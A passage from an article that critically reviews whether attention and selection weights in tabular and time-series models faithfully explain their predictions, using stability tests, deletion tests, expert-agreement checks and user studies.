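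On the full set of 30,000 cases, InterpreTabNet scored 0.977, slightly behind a random forest at 0.993. On two small data sets, with 569 and 1,797 cases, it scored 0.23 and 0.21. More data probably makes the masks more stable, but the design exaggerates the effect, because models trained on more of the same cases should agree more anyway. If Wa and colleagues drew their samples independently, two samples of 2,333 from the 21,000 training cases would share about 11% of their cases, and two samples of 10,000 would share about 48%.

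The score is also flawed because it can rise when the models agree less. When all the correlations exceed 0.9, Wa and colleagues use the plain average of the correlations instead of the points. Nine models give 36 pairs, and if every pair correlates at 0.95, the score is 0.95. If one of those correlations falls to 0.89, the points apply and the score rises to 0.994.

A method can also give stable results because every run starts from the same values. *MAFS* (2026) describes single-head attention as sensitive to its starting values and proposes starting from the scores of simple filters instead. This should make the runs more alike, but if training hardly changes the weights from the filter scores, the agreement shows only that the filters give the same scores every time.

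Other selection methods also vary when repeated. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) repeatedly selected 100 codes from medical records, using a different random resample of the patients each time. It compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either. SHAP values from a tree ensemble averaged 0.77, which corresponds to about 87 shared codes. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso, averaged 0.69, or about 82 shared codes, probably because many of the codes are correlated. An attention-based selector with similar figures would be no less stable than these commonly used methods.

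### Stable weights can still mislead

*Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) combined both kinds of experiment. Its networks infer the parameters of a simulated brain signal from a set of features, each multiplied by a learned weight called a gate. One version computes the gates independently, and the other makes them compete through a softmax. For comparison, the study removed one feature at a time, retrained from scratch and recorded how much accuracy fell. It repeated all of this with nine random seeds.

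The gates ranked features consistently across the seeds, and the independent and competing versions agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But their rankings were negatively correlated with the losses from retraining, at −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for competing ones, and the gates gave the least importance to the feature whose removal did the most harm. The reported p-value of 0.0039 is the smallest the test can give with nine seeds, so the correlation was negative for every seed.

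The study concludes that the gates were plausible but not faithful. A negative correlation alone would not prove this, because a network may depend heavily on a feature that has a near copy, even though a retrained network could do without it. The stronger evidence is that the gates ranked last a feature that retrained networks could not replace. The network with independent gates must have used this feature, since it was as accurate as one without gates ($R^2$ of 0.792 and 0.791). A later layer could have amplified the feature after the gate had shrunk it.

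FocusLearn computes its weights differently, so the result does not carry over directly. But it does show that agreement between runs is not enough to establish which variables a model depends on most. Even if FocusLearn selected the same ten variables in every run, the model might still depend mainly on those near the bottom of the list.

### A repeat-run check

The following procedure can test an attention-based selection, using only the training period to choose variables and reserving a later period to measure accuracy.

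1. Train the selector 20 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Save the selected variables, the curves and the test error from each run.
2. Before training, add a few artificial series that vary as smoothly as the real ones but have no connection with the target.
3. Repeat the 20 runs, leaving out a different block of consecutive weeks or months each time. Whole blocks matter because removing single hours leaves near copies behind.
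4. Train the final predictor from scratch on the selected variables, on all variables, on several random lists of the same length and on the rejected variables. Tune each version with equal effort.

The first result to check is the share of runs that selected each variable. If carbon monoxide appears in all 20, its true share is probably at least 86%, since a variable with a lower share would appear in all 20 less than 5% of the time. If rain is selected no more often than the artificial series, its selection in any single run is uninformative.

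For the lists as a whole, raw overlap is misleading. Any two lists of ten electrodes from 14 must share at least six, and random lists share 7.1 on average. The index from the coral study corrects for this. When every list has $n$ of $N$ variables and two runs share $\bar{r}$ variables on average, it comes down to

$$\Phi = \frac{\bar{r} - n^2/N}{n - n^2/N}.$$

Suppose the Beijing runs each select ten of 16 inputs, with seven inputs in every list, six in half of them and three in none. Two runs then share 8.4 inputs on average, while random lists would share 6.25, so $\Phi$ = (8.4 − 6.25)/(10 − 6.25), or about 0.58. The breakdown is more useful than this single number because it shows that seven inputs are selected reproducibly, while the last three places on each list are filled almost at random from the other six.

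Features that are near copies of each other should be reported together. If half of the runs select pressure and the other half select dew point, each is selected in only 50% of runs, but every run selects one of the two, so the result should be reported as "pressure or dew point".

Averaging the weights over the runs is a weaker check than counting selections. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) keeps a coefficient only if its average over repeated runs is more than 1.95 times its standard deviation. This works for coefficients that can be positive or negative, because useless ones tend to average out near zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so a useless variable with an average weight of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would pass. It is therefore better to compare a variable's weight with the weights of the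 artificial series.

The models from the fourth step test sufficiency. If models using only the selected variables predict about as well as those using all the variables, the list is sufficient. If models using random lists do equally well, this accuracy is not evidence for the attention weights. If models using only the rejected variables also do equally well, the practitioner should not describe the selected variables as necessary.

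Repeated training is fairly quick for a model of FocusLearn's size. Su and colleagues report a time of 1,198 seconds for the Beijing data, so 20 runs would take under seven hours on similar hardware, and 20 runs on EEG would take about eight minutes. The curves from these runs should be compared as well as the lists. If sulphur dioxide appears in every run but its curve rises in some and falls in others, the explanation of its effect is unstable even though its selection is stable.

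## Case reports and human judgement

Researchers who apply these models often check an explanation only by asking an expert whether the top-ranked variables make sense. This takes a few minutes, compared with a few hours of computing time for twenty training runs. They have presented attention or selection weights as explanations of forecasts for blast furnaces, blood glucose, irradiated cells and kidney patients, but only the kidney researchers tested the explanation by removing inputs from the trained model.

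### Blast furnace temperature

In *Attention Mechanism for Multivariate Time Series Recurrent Model Interpretability*, Schockaert, Leperlier and Moawad (2020) forecast the temperature of molten iron three hours ahead. They thought process engineers would need an explanation of each forecast before relying on it. Their LSTM takes 500 minutes of data from 48 process variables and applies attention to its hidden states. Since that attention ranks only time steps, they use guided backpropagation, a gradient method, to trace each weighted state back to the readings at the same step. The trace leaves out the earlier readings that also shaped the state.

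On one month of data, the network's error was 12% lower than an ordinary LSTM's. Schockaert and colleagues report that the attention was "in line with known causal and correlation relations" in the furnace, but they do not name the high-ranking variables in the text.

The researchers tested the explanations only on four artificial series. Series A changes at random, B is a tenth of what A was three hours earlier, C is half of B, and D never changes. The network had to forecast B three hours ahead from the other three. It gave more attention to two past changes in A and little to D, which the researchers considered correct. But B three hours from now depends only on A's current value. The current hidden state goes straight to the output layer without an attention weight, so the network could forecast B without the past changes that the explanation highlighted. D was also too easy a distractor,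 because a constant series carries no information. A series that varied as much as A but had no connection with B would have been a better test.

### Glucose forecasts and variable selection networks

A variable selection network turns each variable into a vector, scores each vector with a small network, and converts the scores to weights with a softmax. It then adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to the part of the model that handles time. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) used this component in a network that combines recurrent layers with attention.

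Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025), in *SSM-CGM*, kept the variable selection but replaced the recurrent layers and self-attention with Mamba, a newer design for processing long sequences. Their model forecasts blood glucose over the next hour, using data from glucose sensors and fitness trackers worn by 741 people. Meal flags, stress, heart rate and breathing rate had high weights, which the researchers link to daily rhythms and activity. They did not test whether the forecasts depend on these variables as the weights suggest.

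The data set contains no record of meals, so Isaac and colleagues inferred them from the glucose curve with a second network. This network reads six-hour windows, so it uses glucose readings from after a meal as well as before it. The forecasting model then receives the meal flags for the coming hour as a stand-in for planned meals. If the second network computed those flags from that same hour's glucose, they contain information about the values being forecast, a possibility Isaac and colleagues do not discuss. A high weight on meals could then be faithful to the model, but a doctor who approved of it because food raises blood glucose would be approving for the wrong reason. Retraining with flags based only on glucose readings from before the forecast would show how much the accuracy depends on the later readings.

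*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) tested variable selection weights on synthetic electricity data with a known rule. The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast as accurately as the best other model. It produces one set of weights for past inputs and another for future ones, but neither set resembled the true importances, nor did any weighted sum of the two. Both noise variables also received some weight, although a softmax makes that unavoidable. Hertel and colleagues defined the true importances as SHAP values of the rule, which favours SHAP-based methods such as their own. Still, the result is a good reason not to read Isaac and colleagues' weights as measured importances.

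### Cell survival and the scale of radiation damage

*One scale to rule them all* uses TabNet to predict how many cells survive irradiation in 320 laboratory experiments with protons and carbon ions. Its inputs describe the radiation at several scales. Three give the probability of ionisation clusters of different sizes in a volume a few nanometres across, two describe the energy deposited over a micrometre, and one is linear energy transfer (LET), the average energy a particle deposits along its path.

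The probability for the smallest clusters had the highest mask weight, while LET played a modest role overall. The researchers conclude that the model combines several scales and that the smaller ones generally matter more. They compared the masks with radiobiology but did not remove inputs or retrain the model without them.

For carbon ions, the weight on the micrometre inputs peaked near the energy where additional ionisation stops killing more cells, and the researchers treat this as support for their interpretation. *One scale to rule them all* also discusses an earlier study that found the micrometre scale dominates for high-energy carbon ions at low doses, whereas the masks gave more weight to the nanometre scale. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to how the two studies describe the radiation. They may be right, but the comparison hardly tests the masks if only agreement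 counts as evidence.

The inputs are also correlated, because they all describe the same particle tracks. The researchers write that sparsemax deals with this by making the model focus on a few inputs at each step. They do not test this claim, and I see no reason to expect it to be true. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, forcing a choice between them can make the ranking more arbitrary.

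### Kidney disease and a deletion test

In *Chain-of-Influence*, Li and Padman (2025) predict which patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure. Their data contain 38 variables from eight visits for each of 1,422 patients, 6% of whom progressed. Two recurrent networks compute weights for the visits and the features, and a Transformer processes the weighted inputs. Diabetes ranked first, and healthcare spending, haemoglobin and two variables labelled S4 and S5 (apparently stages 4 and 5 of the disease) also ranked high. The nephrologists who worked with Li and Padman agreed with the patterns.

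Li and Padman calculated each variable's score from the attention weights, the first layer's weights and the reading itself. The score leaves out the Transformer and the output network, which could amplify or cancel any variable's effect, so it needs to be tested. They masked variables in the trained model and measured the change in the logit, the logarithm of the predicted odds.

| Variables masked | Highest-ranked | Middle-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
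| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 6%, a change of 0.51 in log-odds would move the risk to about 10% or 4%. Masking whole visits gave the same order, as did a repeat on a large intensive-care dataset.

This is much better evidence than the nephrologists' approval, and it is more informative than Joshi and Hauskrecht's comparison of only the top and bottom variables because it includes a middle group. However, part of the order may result from how the scoring and masking work. A reading of zero gets a score of zero, and masking it changes nothing if masking means replacing readings with zero. Li and Padman also did not check whether another ranking would have done better.

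Li and Padman's deletion tests do not cover the chains of influence in their paper's title. They define the influence of one variable on another at a later visit by multiplying together the first variable's score at the earlier visit, the second variable's score at the later visit, and the attention between the two visits. That attention is the same whichever two variables are compared, so for any given pair of visits, two variables with large scores get a strong link even if they are unrelated.

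### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

A competent model will usually rely on variables that experts consider important, and experts will find many different rankings sensible. If the nephrologists would accept 20 of the 38 variables as plausible, a top five drawn at random would contain at least four plausible variables about 20% of the time.

Correlated variables make the problem worse. Doctors assign the stages of kidney disease mainly from the eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. A model could get its information about kidney function from the stage alone and still give the eGFR one of its highest attention weights. A nephrologist would find that ranking sensible, even though changing the eGFR would not change the prediction. The eGFR ranked 6th in Li and Padman's network and 14th in RETAIN, which was trained on the same patients. The two models may differ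 in how much they use kidney function, or they may take the same information from different variables.

Even the top rank of diabetes is open to doubt. Among patients who progressed to kidney failure, 73% had diabetes, compared with 59% of the others. Stage 5 separates the two groups better on its own, at 49% and 21%. Diabetes could still matter more in combination with other variables, but its clinical reputation is not enough to establish that it does.

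A similar problem arises when several inputs measure the same thing. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) forecasts river flow with precipitation data from three sources. Precipitation had the highest weights, as hydrologists would expect, and one source had more weight than the other two. But the forecast might be just as good with the weight divided differently among the sources. *OmniTFT* (2025), a forecasting model for intensive care, adds up the weights within groups of variables because the weight can be spread thinly across many correlated inputs.

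### What a surprising variable can reveal

Disagreement with experts is often more useful than agreement, because it gives the researcher something to check. Isaac and colleagues' model also weights inputs that stay fixed for each person. It gave the participant's ID number a weight of 0.47 and diabetes status only 0.09, although no doctor would consider an ID number a cause of high blood glucose.

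Isaac and colleagues take the weight on participant ID to mean that individual differences matter for forecasting, but the model may instead be relying on recognising people. They tested it on the final hour of each participant's recording, so it had already trained on every person in the test. If it does rely on recognising them, it may forecast much worse for a new patient, whose ID was not in the training data. Testing it on people left out of training would show how much worse.

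Hertel and colleagues applied their own SHAP-based model to real electricity data and found that, unexpectedly, the absence of a holiday raised the forecast on December weekdays. They suggest that the model had learned to treat low demand as normal for the month and ordinary working weeks as the exception. Such a model might forecast poorly if the Christmas break became shorter.

A surprising attention weight can be an error in the explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than a finding. An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the task, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. An expert who rejects every implausible explanation would therefore discard the ones that reveal a bad model.

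### Attention that people found sensible

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) measured plausibility and faithfulness in the same models. Their LSTM reads a sentence and predicts how one person or thing in it feels about another. In one version, they trained the attention to match words that human annotators had marked as showing the feeling, which raised accuracy on news sentences from 62.4% to 68.7%.

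They then showed crowd workers the attention weights for sentences that both versions had classified correctly. The workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time and noted which word affected the model's confidence most. A reader who checked the words in order of trained attention weight, starting with the highest, would need to check 17 on average to find that word. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total weight, worse than the 0.5 they expected from a random baseline.

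That baseline is too strict, because 0.5 is right only if the weights are spread evenly. Suppose one word in a 30-word sentence has 80% of the weight and the others share the rest equally. If the attention were unrelated to influence, the average would be 0.87. The 0.688 therefore does not prove that the attention was worse than guessing. The rank is easier to interpret. A random order would also take 17 words on average in a 33-word sentence, so the attention probably did little to help find the word that mattered most, although people nearly always found it sensible.

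The same training worked much better on sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another. For correct predictions, the average number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked phrases explains the difference. Annotators marked fewer than two words per sentence in this set but more than four in the news sentences, including words the model may not need. Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore improve together, but the crowd workers' ratings did not reveal the case where the attention was unfaithful.

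### User studies on time series

Baer and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of an explanation matters to the people who read it. They showed 200 participants curves with a highlighted stretch and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each curve. The correct class depended on whether a short section contained a peak or a valley. The researchers used no real AI, so they could control exactly how much of the highlighting covered that section. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then classified 20 without it. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

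| Highlighting on the right section | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their sense of understanding fell less than their accuracy. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still did at 55% overlap, where they did barely better than guessing. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. The study concerns stretches of time in a single series, so it does not show how people would read a list of variables.

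Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, explained models with a few selected examples of their forecasts instead of weights. In their study, 103 participants saw six of a model's stock price forecasts and then tried to pick the same model's forecast from three options. They were right 77% of the time with the new method's examples and 68% with an older method's, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

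Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three intensive-care doctors about a model that forecasts heart rate. The doctors called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw, including randomly chosen ones. They still wanted feature importance or a heatmap to understand particular predictions. One of them noticed from the examples that the model relied heavily on the three most recent readings. The researchers could confirm this because they knew the setting that controls how quickly the model discounts older data.
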